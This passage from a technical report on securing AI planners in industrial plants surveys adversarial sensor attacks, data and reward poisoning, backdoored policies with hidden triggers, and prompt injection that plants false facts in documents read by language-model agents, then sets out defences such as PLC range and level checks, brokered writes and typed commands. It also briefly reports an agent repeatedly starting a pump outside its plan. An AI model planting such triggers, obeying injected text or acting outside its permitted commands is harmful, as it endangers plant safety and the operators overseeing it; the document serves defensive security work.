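In its worst case, the best Arms Race controller still produced about 8% more power than the baseline. The other controllers lost 32% and 39% in their worst cases, with the larger loss coming from the controller trained on noise. That controller had been trained on biases just as large, so its loss came mainly from how the adversary chose and timed the errors. In one run, the adversary sent false signals, including a power reading of zero for the rear turbine, and the controller called for angles so extreme that Quick and colleagues think they would probably break a real turbine. Against the same adversary, an Arms Race controller produced 15.76% more power than the baseline.

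The 8% figure should be treated with some caution. It comes from the best controller in a series, which the researchers chose for its average result against the adversaries and tested on five wind cases. Within the Arms Race, the adversaries consistently beat their corresponding controllers, so 8% is only the worst result against a few selected attackers, and a new attacker might do better. Quick and colleagues also warn that repeating the training from a different random start would almost certainly give different results, and they doubt that any of the three methods would ever converge.

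Adversarial training also damaged some controllers' ordinary performance. One Arms Race controller effectively lost the ability to work with clean readings, and another lost the ability to handle ordinary noise, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Synthetic Self Play gave the best results on clean data for most of its series, then lost that ability after the eighth round. This is a serious drawback because a plant has accurate readings nearly every day. Wu and colleagues add that adversarial training needs a lot of computation and that more sophisticated attacks may still succeed against the best current defences.

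The study also included a controller that chose its angles by running a wake simulation instead of a trained policy. False readings could push its performance down to the baseline but no lower. The researchers built that limit into the experiment by letting the false readings reach only the wake simulation, while the turbines still measured their angles from the true wind direction. The result therefore doesn't show that limiting a controller's actions works better than training it to resist attack. Quick and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could also falsify the wind direction used by the turbines might turn them all the way round.

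Even so, the comparison favours limiting commands over relying on training. If a limit depends on a signal the attacker cannot reach, an engineer can work out the worst case in advance, which nobody can do for the Arms Race controller. The limit still has to be the right one, because a series of permitted outflow commands can fill the tank.

### The voltage-control study

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, simulated attacks on a trained policy controlling a standard electricity network with 123 connection points and 20 solar installations. Once an hour, the policy set the inverters, capacitors, transformer taps and batteries to keep every voltage within 5% of its nominal value and waste little power. The attacker had full knowledge of the policy's internals and could shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of nominal. It used that knowledge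 to calculate which shifts would steer the policy towards its worst action. One version of the attack did this in a single step, and the other refined the shifts 20 times.

Each result below covers 50 simulated days. Rewards closer to zero are better, and a violation is one voltage outside the 5% band in one hour.

| Policy trained on | Reward without attack | Single-step attack: reward and violations | Refined attack: reward and violations |
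|---|---|---|---|
| Clean readings | −7.11 (650 violations) | −23.34, 3,000 | −19.96, 5,437 |
| Single-step attacks | −6.88 | −9.43, 0 | −10.35, 257 |
| Refined attacks | −6.73 | −9.16, 0 | −8.49, 0 |

Against the ordinary policy, the refined attack caused far more violations than the single-step attack but reduced the reward less. An assessor who compared the attacks by reward alone would therefore misidentify the worst case. Training on the single-step attack also left the policy vulnerable to the refined one.

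Adversarial training hurt performance on clean readings in the wind farm, but slightly improved it here. Chung and Zhang suggest this is because the attacks exposed the policy to a wider range of conditions. The ordinary policy also had room to improve, since it broke the voltage limits 650 times without any attack. One drawback was equipment use, as the policy trained on refined attacks switched devices 8.69 times an hour under the single-step attack, compared with 6.24 under the refined one.

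The zeros in the table are encouraging, but they come from a narrow test. Both test attacks were types the researchers had also used for training, and both kept to the same 10% limit. A larger error, or an error in a battery reading instead of a voltage reading, could produce a different result.

### Poisoned data and rewards

Poisoned training can harm the plant long after the attacker has left, even when every sensor reads correctly. The simplest way to poison training is probably to change the reward. If someone changes the target level in the tank's training score from 2.5 m to 3.9 m, the planner learns to hold the tank just below the horn at 4.0 m. At the worst-case flows, this leaves 17 minutes before the trip instead of 57. The planner still gets an excellent score because it is scored against the altered target.

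Altered plant records are harder to spot. Engineers often fit a process model to the historian's data, or calculate a controller directly from it. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can alter these records so that every linear controller that looks stable on them is unstable on the real plant. The attacker doesn't need to know the plant's equations or the design method.

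In a system with one variable, a stable controller multiplies any deviation by a number between −1 and 1 at each step, so the deviation shrinks. The false records describe a plant whose multiplier differs from the real one by 2 or more. An engineer who gets the apparent multiplier between −1 and 1 therefore leaves the real one outside that range, and real deviations grow. Digge and colleagues also show that a smaller shift does not guarantee this, because some controllers would still work.

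Suppose the engineer designed the tank's controller so that deviations should vanish in one step, but the true multiplier is 2, so a level 0.1 m too high becomes 0.2 m too high after 15 minutes and 0.4 m after 30. With an inflow of 1.0, the lower limit on the outflow then slows the rise to 0.375 m per interval, and the tank trips after about an hour and a half.

Digge and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables. The false record moved far away from the true one within a few steps, although they call the attack difficult to detect because the false records are consistent with some possible plant. For the tank, a false record like this would show the level swinging from above normal to equally far below and back while inflow matched outflow, which any operator would recognise as wrong. The attack is more worrying for a plant whose behaviour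 nobody knows well, or one where software fits the model and nobody plots the data.

*Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes a simulation of a subtler attack, in which poisoned records destabilised the control loop while the anomaly score stayed close to zero, although the attacker knew the plant's true equations.

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, prove that if an attacker can alter even one stored sensor record, no test of the dataset alone is guaranteed to detect the change, because some poisoned records are identical to the unaltered records of a different plant. For example, if an attacker halves every change in the tank's recorded level, the records exactly match those of a 40-square-metre tank. A planner fitted to them would predict a rise of about 0.26 m in an interval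 when the real rise is 0.525 m.

The proof covers the worst case, and Shinohara and colleagues call their all-knowing attacker unrealistic. It also applies only to someone who has no information besides the data. An engineer can confirm with a tape measure that the tank's base is 20 square metres, and protected copies of some records also help (a later section covers such defences).

### Hidden triggers

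A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the model's inputs. On the tank, a backdoored policy might behave well for months and then order an outflow of 0.5 whenever the last eight readings follow a certain sequence. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) treats this as a design problem in which the policy must control the system near-optimally without the trigger, so that it passes its tests, and harmfully with it. Clean training data does not rule out a backdoor, because an attacker can add one to a policy network after training, as *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes.

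Random testing is unlikely to find such a trigger. The tank has about 7 × 10¹⁶ physically possible reading histories, so a million random tests would have about a one in 70 billion chance of hitting a particular one. Even if a million similar histories all set off the backdoor, the chance of finding one would be about one in 70,000.

The most relevant experiment for planners that rely on forecasts is in *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026). In the simulations, a neural network forecast solar power and similar resources for a local electricity network, and an optimiser used the forecast to schedule the equipment. The researchers poisoned only the forecaster. When a trigger appeared in the recent input data, the forecaster produced a forecast designed to make the optimiser's decisions as costly as possible.

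Averaged over four test networks, the extra cost relative to a perfect schedule rose from 0.013 to 0.185 when the optimiser scheduled power purchases and storage. When it controlled voltage, the gap in its objective rose from 0.110 to 0.873. In one detailed case, the forecast overestimated sunshine, so the battery did not charge enough beforehand, the network bought electricity at peak prices, and the schedule curtailed or interrupted electric car charging. The transformer taps and capacitors operated as usual.

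The backdoor was hard to detect. On one network, the poisoned model's squared error on clean data was 0.050, against 0.046 for an unpoisoned one, and two anomaly detectors did no better than guessing. The damage was mostly financial, though. On average, voltages went outside their limits less than 1% of the time in all three tasks tested. This attack also requires access twice, once to poison the training data and again to place the trigger in the live inputs.

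Chen and colleagues found that an older backdoor method moved the forecast further from its normal shape but caused less damage. Forecast accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a corrupted forecaster is. An assessor has to run the forecast through the optimiser and look at the resulting commands.

### Planted instructions

A language-model agent receives log entries, manual pages, tool results and its operator's instructions as one body of text. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) attributes prompt injection to the model's inability to reliably distinguish which parts of that text carry authority. A sentence planted in a maintenance ticket can therefore change which tool the agent calls, what values it sends, or how it interprets an earlier result. The attacker may not need access to the control network if they can write something the agent will later read.

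Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested five language models on six industrial paperwork tasks, such as turning sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders. They planted text meant to make the models disobey, omit information, change a fact, break the required format or leak something. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. The success rate was 57.0% when the text was hidden in the source document, which is the more likely route in a plant, and 73.2% when it came at the end of the prompt.

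Success rates varied widely between models. The attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three small open models, 55.8% against GPT-4o, and 10.7% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (the paper gives two version numbers for it). Most of these models are old or small, so the 65.1% average probably overstates the risk for a plant that uses a current frontier model.

Attacks that changed a fact worked far better than the others, succeeding in 97% of the maintenance trials. Claude Sonnet never obeyed an order to ignore its instructions but still accepted false facts 45% of the time, so these attacks are a concern whichever model a plant uses. Watson and colleagues suggest that models accept false facts because a correction to a fact looks like normal work.

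On the tank, the planted text might be a note that the level transmitter reads 0.5 m too high. An agent that subtracts 0.5 m from the reading then behaves like a planner with a biased sensor. Technicians write genuine notes of this kind, and a good agent should act on them. Separating instructions from data perfectly would not stop this attack, because the note contains no instruction. The only remedy is to check the claim against another source, such as the SIS's own level sensor. Simulating the agent's plan, as Vyas and colleagues do, would not help if the simulation starts from the same false level.

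This study used invented documents and counted an attack as successful if tell-tale text appeared in the output. It did not test whether a wrong work order would lead anyone to take a harmful action.

Experiments on general-purpose agents come closer to real actions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also concealed it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who could make 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the contestants could read the agent's whole conversation and adjust their wording, which an outsider writing maintenance tickets could not do.

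The timing of an injection may also matter. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), planted text took over an agent based on GPT-4o-mini in 12 of 20 trials when it arrived in the first tool result, and in none of 20 when it arrived in the fourth or fifth. With so few trials, the true rate at those later positions could still be as high as 16%, so relying on late arrival as a defence would be unwise.

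### How far the results carry over

None of these experiments took place in a working plant, and they make very different assumptions about the attacker.

| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and colleagues | The true state, and how the controller reacts over many practice runs | All the sensor readings, within limits |
| Chung and Zhang | The entire policy | Voltage readings, within limits |
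| Digge and colleagues | The plant's records | The stored records |
| Chen and colleagues | The inputs and outputs of the forecaster and optimiser | Training data and live inputs |
| Watson and colleagues | Roughly what the task is | A document or the prompt |

The attackers in the two studies of false measurements need the most knowledge. In the wind-farm study, each round of training took 250,000 steps. That would take about 29 days on a real wind farm, at one decision every 10 seconds. The same number of steps would take about seven years on the tank, where the planner decides every 15 minutes. Nobody could practise on a live plant for that long without being noticed, so the attacker needs a simulator and a copy of the planner. This is a good reason to keep the process model and the model file confidential. Poisoning records and planting text require much less knowledge, and the difficulty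 is getting access to the database or the document.

Moving from a simulator to real equipment can weaken an attack, but not reliably. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, trained backdoored policies in simulation and ran them on a small wheeled robot, with a printed patch on the floor as the trigger. Three earlier methods with high reported success in simulation made the real robot misbehave in only 21% to 57% of trials, partly because the attackers controlled what the camera saw but not the laser scanner's input. A new method designed for that problem worked in 83.5% of trials. Without the patch, the robot reached its goal 89.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy. Plants have the same partial protection if some of their sensors are out of the attacker's reach, but an attacker who expects this can adapt.

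The effect of plant size is harder to account for. Two turbines or a four-variable reactor give an attacker few readings to falsify. A refinery has thousands, so there are more places to hide an error but also more measurements that would contradict it. No experiment on a full-sized plant seems to have tested which effect is larger.

None of these studies reports a confirmed attack on a learned planner in a working OT system. Stuxnet and Triton did not target learned planners, nor did the ransomware attack that led to the 2021 Colonial Pipeline shutdown, which Chigullapally and colleagues also discuss. The case for defending planners against these three mechanisms therefore rests on proofs, simulations and small laboratory tests.

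That is weaker evidence than a record of incidents, but the lack of known cases is not very reassuring. Few plants let a learned planner write its own setpoints, so there have been few targets, and most OT networks have no monitoring. If a false reading caused a planner to trip a tank, the plant's records would show a low level followed by a low outflow command. A failed transmitter would leave the same records, unless someone had kept a second, independent measurement of the level.

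## Choosing where the planner runs and what it may command

No training method tested so far makes a planner immune to false readings, poisoned records or planted text, so an assessor also has to limit what a misled planner can do. Much of that limit comes from design choices that are easiest to make before installation: where the planner runs, what data it receives, whether it writes to the controller itself, which setpoints it may write, and how fast it may change them.

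### On site or in the cloud

A cloud service lets the vendor update the model centrally, rent computing power as needed and pool data from several plants. Many of the strongest language models are available only as hosted services. But CISA and its partners warn that a cloud connection can add delay and create an attack path from the internet, and that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government's orders.

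Delay hardly matters for a slow planner, since the level in the example tank rises only 3 mm in five seconds at worst-case flows. A lost connection is more serious. If the link fails while the outflow is 0.5 cubic metres a minute and the inflow then rises to 1.2, the tank goes from its normal level to the trip level in 57 minutes, and internet outages of an hour are not rare.

A closed-loop planner should normally run on site, since a trained policy for one tank runs comfortably on an ordinary industrial computer. Training takes far more computation, but the plant can do it in the cloud if it checks the model file (for example, by verifying its signature) before loading it.

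CISA and its partners advise owners to ask vendors whether a product can run on site without a continuous connection, and to keep the ability to turn off its AI features. Some vendors expect to sell AI that runs on site. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric Iconics Digital Solutions predicts two kinds: self-contained language models and smaller models built for one purpose.

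If an owner chooses the cloud, the zone model still applies. A specification on connected industrial devices from IEC (2025) covers virtual as well as physical zones and conduits, so the hosted planner can have its own zone. The contract should state who handles access, incidents and audits. Advisory mode is much safer for such a planner because a person must act on its advice before any valve moves.

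### Which zone, and which data leave it

An on-site planner could run inside the PLC, on a server at the site-wide level, or on the business network. The PLC offers the shortest path to the valve, but the planner would then share a computer with the control program. Many modern PLCs run extra applications beside the main program, and a compromised application can change the variables the main program uses (Abbas and Xu, 2026, *MARS*). If the planner ran on the business network, every command would have to cross the boundary that plants most want to keep closed. That leaves the site-wide level, preferably in a zone that contains only the planner.

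The planner needs data from the historian, but putting them in the same zone is risky. Many people have reason to read the historian, while only the planner needs to command the PLC. If the planner and historian share a zone, an intruder who gains access to read the historian can also try to write to the PLC.

In a laboratory study, *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents attack real PLCs connected to simulated processes. Of the 142 runs that read data from the controller, 141 also wrote to it. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable, so the figure does not describe a well-configured plant. More detailed process data also helped the attackers, raising the share of relevant writes that led to a lasting disturbance from 44% to 64%. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose keeping detailed monitoring data separate from write permission, though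 they did not test that defence. In the tank example, screens and analysts would get a read-only copy of the measurements, and only the planner's account could submit an outflow.

When data leave OT, CISA and its partners are most protective of engineering information such as network diagrams, control logic and safety documents, because attackers can use it for years. Level and flow readings become less useful to an attacker sooner, though they can reveal how the plant operates. The agencies recommend exporting only the features or summaries that the model needs. For the tank, 15-minute averages of level and outflow might be enough for training. The vendor does not need to know that the SIS trips at 4.5 m, because the planner can work to a limit of 4.0 m.

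Language-model agents make this harder. Vyas and colleagues' agents used almost exactly the material the agencies want to protect, including piping diagrams. A plant that wants such an agent therefore has a strong reason to host the model itself.

### One-way links and brokered writes

A one-way link, often called a data diode, is hardware that can carry data in only one direction. It might be an optical fibre with a light source at the plant end and only a detector at the other. The plant can send readings out, but nobody outside can send anything back through the link, even with stolen passwords. CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfer for data that must reach business networks, with a staging buffer where the plant can audit what leaves.

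This suits advisory mode very well. The planner runs outside the control network and shows its recommendation on a separate screen, and an operator types the value into the control system. An intruder on the planner's server can affect the valve only by giving the operator bad advice. However, operators have to type in up to 96 values a day and may mistype some.

A closed-loop planner cannot communicate with the plant through a single one-way link, because it must receive readings and send setpoints back. Moving the planner to the plant side solves this, but the link then protects only the data passing from the plant to the outside world. Adding a second one-way link in the opposite direction recreates a two-way connection, although a much narrower one than an ordinary network cable.

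The usual way to narrow the return path is a brokered write, in which the planner submits a request and a separate program decides whether to forward it. The broker can sit in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a small network between two others that lets neither connect directly to the other. On the tank, it could work like this:

1. A gateway in the control zone sends the latest level and outflow to a buffer in the DMZ.
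2. The planner reads the buffer and submits a request for an outflow of, say, 1.1.
3. The broker checks the planner's identity and the format and range of the request, and logs the result.
4. The gateway collects the request and passes it to the PLC, which makes its own checks.

The control side opens every connection to the DMZ, so its firewall can refuse all incoming ones. PLC Security's *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a list of 20 programming rules for controllers, similarly advises that on serial links to third parties, the owner's equipment should initiate communication and the other party should only respond. If a plant cannot arrange that, the list suggests using a separate PLC as a buffer. CISA and its partners prefer routing new connections through the plant's existing DMZ to opening another path.

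Agencies led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also published principles for secure OT connectivity in 2026. They want designers to build security into connections from the outset, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Agencies Release New Guidance to Secure Industrial Networks*. This is good advice for connecting a planner, because a broker is hard to add once an integrator has given the planner a direct login to every PLC.

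The broker's access also has to be limited. In Booz Allen's tests, a gateway with open sessions to fourteen devices gave the intruder access to all of them. A broker for the tank needs access to only one setpoint on one PLC. If it can write to anything else, it becomes a better target than the planner.

### The seven requirements of IEC 62443-3-3

Most plants will have to show how these choices fit the technical requirements of IEC 62443-3-3. Control Global's *IEC 62443 and zero trust* (2025) calls this standard the most referenced document in the series. The standard groups its requirements under seven headings, and a learned planner affects some of them more than others.

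1. **Identification and authentication** applies unchanged. Open Security Architecture's *IEC 62443-3-3* lists a requirement to identify software processes and devices as well as people, so the planner needs its own account. If it logs in as an operator, nobody can tell afterwards which of them moved the valve.
2. **Use control** also applies unchanged. It limits what each account may do, and the planner's account should be able to request an outflow and nothing else.
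3. **System integrity** needs adapting. A checksum can show that nobody has altered the model file since an engineer approved it. If an attacker had already poisoned the training data, the checksum will faithfully protect the poisoned model. Integrity checks therefore have to begin with the data.
4. **Data confidentiality** keeps its methods but covers more. The model file, the training score and any prompts sent to a language model all contain knowledge of the plant.
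5. **Restricted data flow** applies unchanged. It is the requirement behind segmentation, including the DMZ and the one-way link.
6. **Timely response to events** needs better logs. An ordinary log shows which account ordered 0.5 and when. To find out whether someone misled the planner, an investigator also needs the readings it received, the model version and the output.
7. **Resource availability** needs a change of aim. Engineers normally try to keep every component running, but here the tank has to stay under control when the planner stops. The planner must also not take computing time that the PLC needs.

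None of the seven requirements covers whether a command is right for the state of the plant, so an authorised planner could meet them all and still order 0.5 when the tank is nearly full. Input validation, part of system integrity, comes closest. An owner could interpret it to include checking the command against the tank level, but could also satisfy an auditor by checking only that the number is between 0.5 and 1.5.

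### Whether zones and conduits are enough

Some experienced people see no gap here. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that anyone who follows the IEC 62443 series "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones block every connection the owner has not explicitly allowed, so AI inside a zone cannot connect to anything outside it. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, says in the same article that AI does not fundamentally change how plants should manage security.

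Segmentation would stop a vendor's hidden AI feature from sending plant data to the vendor, and most outsiders from reaching the planner. Some evidence suggests that basic controls are the common weakness. In an IBM survey cited in the article, 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. But these were mostly office systems, and the figures do not show how many organisations without a breach also lacked the controls.

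Reynolds's argument fails for a closed-loop planner because the damage passes through connections the owner has explicitly allowed. A false level reading arrives through one permitted conduit, and a bad outflow command leaves through another. Lauren Blocker, also of Rockwell, adds that unexpected changes can signal a compromise even when they come from an authenticated account. That helps when an account rarely changes anything, but the planner may change its setpoint 96 times a day, so someone still has to decide which changes are unexpected.

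Zero trust assumes that an intruder may already be inside the network. It has the same limit if a plant uses it only to check identities, because a genuine planner that has received a false reading passes every identity check. ExecutiveGov reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has followed CISA's April guide with its own zero-trust guidance for OT, mainly for national security and defence systems. The guidance calls for continuous verification of users, devices, workflows and communications. The assumption behind zero trust is more useful here than the identity checks, because a programmer who assumes that the planner may be compromised will make the PLC test each command before acting on it.

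The MARS system checks which program wrote a value as well as the value itself. In Abbas and Xu's factory testbed, a tag reader's program classified each workpiece as valid or for disposal, and a robot arm moved it accordingly. A compromised diagnostic program wrote "discard" before the reader had finished, and the arm sent a good piece to the discard station. Checking only the value would have missed the attack, because "discard" was a normal value written by the wrong program.

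MARS uses a list of which programs may change each variable, and it works out which program made a change by running a virtual copy of the PLC. It detected the unauthorised write in all 150 live runs, identified the program responsible in 140, and raised no false alarms in 59,810 ordinary updates. These are good results against an intruder who writes to another program's variable. But Abbas and Xu exclude misuse by a program that already has permission to write the variable, so the results don't cover a misled planner with that permission.

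So the owner should keep the zones and conduits, and add checks at the PLC on what each command would do to the tank.

### Choosing what the planner may write

The list of writable setpoints should be short, and each entry needs a justification. A setpoint is a reasonable candidate if its worst permitted value does harm slowly, another barrier would catch that harm, and an operator can reverse it. The tank's outflow meets all three conditions. At 0.5, the tank takes 57 minutes to reach the trip, the SIS can act, and an operator can open the valve.

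The planner should not be able to change the alarm level. Raising the level at which the horn sounds from 4.0 m to 5.0 m would spill nothing, but operators would lose their warning of whatever happens next. For similar reasons, the planner should have no access to the SIS, the PLC program, or the switch between advisory and closed-loop mode.

A system can require human approval for some commands and not others. On the tank, the planner might set any outflow from 0.8 to 1.2 by itself, since that matches the normal inflow, but need an operator's approval for anything outside that range. Operators would then see fewer requests and have more reason to read each one. The threshold should apply to the outflow itself and not only to the size of each change, because an attacker could otherwise reach 0.5 in small steps that never need approval.

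### Checks inside the PLC

A PLC should validate its own inputs because an intruder on the network can send messages straight to it and skip any check on the operator screen or the planner's server. Programmers long assumed that a PLC hardly needed to do this because a physical process produces its inputs and keeps them within natural limits. ISA's *Building a Resilient World* calls this assumption false because it ignores malicious inputs and because setpoints, timers and counters do not come from sensors.

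PLC Security recommends separate memory blocks for reading, writing and validating. On the tank, the planner would write its request to a holding register, and the PLC would copy it to the working setpoint only after it had passed every check. The PLC should also confirm that the whole request has arrived, because half of an old number joined to half of a new one could form a value the planner never requested.

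A range check in the PLC rejects any outflow below 0.5 or above 1.5. Such a check would have helped at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, where, according to PLC Security, the system let an operator enter a setpoint thousands of times higher than the process normally needed.

The PLC's response to a rejected command matters as much as the limits. PLC Security offers two options, a harmless default or the last correct value, and its worked example replaces an invalid valve pressure with zero. Doing the same with the tank's outflow would be dangerous. An attacker could send an outflow of 9, the PLC would replace it with zero and close the outlet, and the tank would trip in 33 minutes instead of 57. Keeping the last accepted outflow and alerting the operator is better here. MITRE's *Validate Program Inputs* (2023) gives similar general advice, which is to use a predetermined safe value or enter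 a known safe state, and to log or alert.

**Operating mode.** The tank's planner learned to run normal production, so the PLC should ignore it during start-up, cleaning and maintenance, and after a trip. Only an operator should be able to change the mode. PLC Security's rule on modes applies to the controller, which should raise an alarm whenever it leaves its normal running state. This alarm is also worth having, because someone who can reprogram the PLC can delete all these checks.

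PLC Security suggests checking the plausibility of readings by comparing a tank's level with the flow through it, since the change in volume must equal the net flow. The example tank has no inflow meter, but its inflow stays between 0.8 and 1.2. With the outflow at 0.5, the level must rise by 0.225 to 0.525 m in 15 minutes. If the level reading stays flat, either the level transmitter or the flow meter is wrong, and the PLC should stop accepting the planner's commands.

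This makes the false-level attack much harder. If the true and displayed levels both start at 2.5 m, the displayed level must be at least 3.36 m by the time the true level reaches 4.5 m, or it fails the check. A normally working planner would have raised the outflow well before then. An attacker can still build up an error gradually, by as much as 0.3 m per interval at maximum inflow. An inflow meter would reduce that limit to little more than the meters' own error.

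**Agreement with the level.** The PLC can also calculate where a command would take the tank if the inflow were at its worst. To keep the level at or below 4.0 m after 15 minutes, it requires

outflow ≥ 1.2 − (4.0 − level) × 20 ÷ 15.

Below about 3.48 m, this rule leaves the ordinary minimum outflow of 0.5 unchanged. It requires at least 0.8 at 3.7 m and at least 1.2 at 4.0 m, where the tank level can no longer rise. The PLC should repeat the calculation every 15 minutes, even if no new command arrives, and raise the outflow itself if necessary. A similar rule can protect the lower trip.

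These limits make up the tank's operating envelope, the set of states and commands within which the planner may act. The level rule catches an authorised but wrong command, whether it came from poisoned data or a bad reward. It depends on an accurate level reading and an inflow no higher than 1.2, so the SIS still needs its own sensor. The rule does not stop the planner from wasting energy or missing production targets at safe levels. A tank is an easy case because engineers can predict its level with one line of arithmetic, but they may not be able to write an equally simple rule for a distillation column.

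A command can be harmful just because it is late. PLC Security recommends a watchdog timer on third-party links and an alert for unexpected inactivity, but it has no rule for rejecting stale commands, so the programmer has to add a timeout. The PLC can number each set of readings it sends out, and the planner can return that number with its command. If the number is more than two minutes old, the PLC rejects the command. The tank level can change by at most 0.07 m in that time. The PLC would also reject yesterday's order for 0.5 if an attacker replayed it. An attacker who can forge messages could insert a current number, so the broker also has to authenticate each request.

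The PLC should also hand over to the fallback controller if no valid command arrives for 20 minutes. With this limit, if valid commands stop while the outflow is at 1.0, the level can rise by no more than 0.2 m before the handover.

### How fast the outflow may change

PLC Security has no rule for the speed of setpoint changes either, but one is easy to write. Suppose the PLC lets the planner change the outflow by at most 0.1 cubic metres a minute in each 15-minute cycle. Moving from the middle of the range, 1.0, to the minimum of 0.5 then takes five cycles instead of one.

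The table shows the effect of the speed limit alone, without the level rule, at the maximum inflow of 1.2 and starting from 2.5 m.

| Cycle | Outflow without limit | Level at end of cycle | Outflow with limit | Level at end of cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.03 m | 0.9 | 2.73 m |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.55 m | 0.8 | 3.03 m |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.08 m | 0.7 | 3.40 m |
| 4 | 0.5 | Trip at 57 min | 0.6 | 3.85 m |
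| 5 | | | 0.5 | 4.38 m |

With the limit, the tank trips after about 79 minutes instead of 57. The horn still sounds only 14 minutes before the trip, because the outflow has reached 0.5 by then in both cases. The operator gets more warning only if the PLC detects the pattern of cuts that the limit creates. An alert at the third successive cut while the level is rising gives the operator about 49 minutes to act.

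The PLC must measure the 15 minutes with its own clock. If it only limits each message to a change of 0.1, an attacker can make a change of 0.5 in five seconds by sending five messages.

A limit of 0.1 has little effect on the tank in normal operation. If the inflow jumps from 0.8 to 1.2, the planner takes four cycles to match it, and the level rises by 0.45 m in the meantime. A tank at its normal level can easily absorb that.

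The speed limit can do harm during recovery from an attack. Suppose an attacker has driven the outflow down to 0.5 while the inflow is 1.2. Once the attack ends, an uncompromised planner needs seven cycles to bring the outflow back to 1.2, and the tank level rises another 1.58 m during those cycles. The limit would therefore cause any tank already above about 2.9 m to trip. The level rule should override the speed limit when the two conflict, and the speed limit should not apply to operators or the fallback controller.

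### Tools and commands for language-model agents

All these checks apply to a language-model agent too, but an agent needs further limits because it can also call tools, and planted text may lead it to misuse any of them.

An agent should have only the tools its task requires. For the tank, it needs one to read the level and flow, one to run the simulation and one to propose an outflow. A general tool that writes to any register would let a planted sentence change the alarm limits, and a command shell would let it reach nearly everything. Mike Carr of Xona Systems, which sells secure access products for industry, told Food Engineering that owners should know what data an AI tool can see and which devices it can control. He would isolate such tools from production equipment and require human approval for any change they recommend. These rules are too strict for a closed-loop planner, but sensible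 for agents that write whole procedures.

Commands should be typed, meaning each has fixed fields with fixed kinds of content. A proposal for the tank might contain the tank's name, an outflow between 0.5 and 1.5, and the number of the reading it is based on. The agent can explain the proposal to the operator in a separate text field, but no program should act on that text.

Leaving fields out of the command also helps. For example, the agent may believe the planted note's claim that the level transmitter reads 0.5 m too high and propose too low an outflow, but the command has no field for a corrected level. The PLC applies the level rule to its own reading, so the note can influence the agent's choice without loosening the limit.

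Ordinary, deterministic code should validate each command before anything executes it. Such code gives the same answer for the same input, so engineers can test it as they would any other program. A second language model is a poor substitute, because text that causes the first to issue a bad command may also cause the second to approve it.

Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues built this division into a system that chooses defences for network gateways, described in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026). Language-model agents proposed combinations from a fixed catalogue of ten measures, such as blocklists and segmentation. A deterministic program then made the final selection and enforced limits on conflicts and resources. In tests of 500 and 1,000 decisions with replayed attack traffic, the system never activated a conflicting combination.

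A perfect score is unsurprising when code rules out every conflict, so it mainly confirms that the code worked. The design also assumes that an attacker may distort the information the agents receive. Such an attacker cannot make the system act outside the catalogue, but may still get it to choose an unsuitable measure from the catalogue. Jamshidi and colleagues tested gateways, not physical plants, where an unsuitable measure could open a valve at the wrong time.

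That is enough protection against some errors. When Vyas and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini agent kept switching on a main pump that the recovery plan did not mention, a validator that accepted only commands to devices in the plan would have refused every time. An agent that starts the right pump at the wrong moment would pass the same test, so the validator also needs rules about the state of the plant, such as the tank's level rule. Designers should also cap retries, because an agent that can keep rewording a rejected command may eventually find a harmful one that the rules allow. After two or three refusals, it is better to call an operator.

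## Protecting the model, its training data and its updates

The checks in the PLC limit what a bad model can do to the tank, but they still allow some risky behavior. A planner trained with an altered score could hold the level at 3.7 m for weeks without breaking the level rule, and at worst-case flows the tank would be only 23 minutes from the trip. To prevent this, the plant has to control the model itself, from the first stored measurement until the planner is retired.

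### From the historian to a training set

Plant owners need to know where each record in their training data came from and who has handled it since. Each stored level reading for the tank should include the transmitter's name, the time and any later correction. The historian should also log every person or program that reads or changes old records. CISA and its partners advise owners to keep control of their training data and to find out how vendors access it, especially from abroad or through the cloud.

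Logs on the historian are little help against an intruder with administrator access to it. One remedy is to calculate a hash of each day's records and store it on a separate system where nobody can overwrite it. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing any reading in the file changes the hash. Each hash covers the tank's 96 sets of readings for that day, and a year of hashes takes up less than 12 kilobytes. Before each retraining, an engineer recalculates the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. A mismatch shows that someone has altered an old record. A full protected copy takes more storage but lets the engineer restore the original.

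Hashes do not help if the readings were already false when the historian stored them, so the training set also needs a check against physics. Each of the tank's records implies an inflow:

implied inflow = outflow + change in level × 20 ÷ 15

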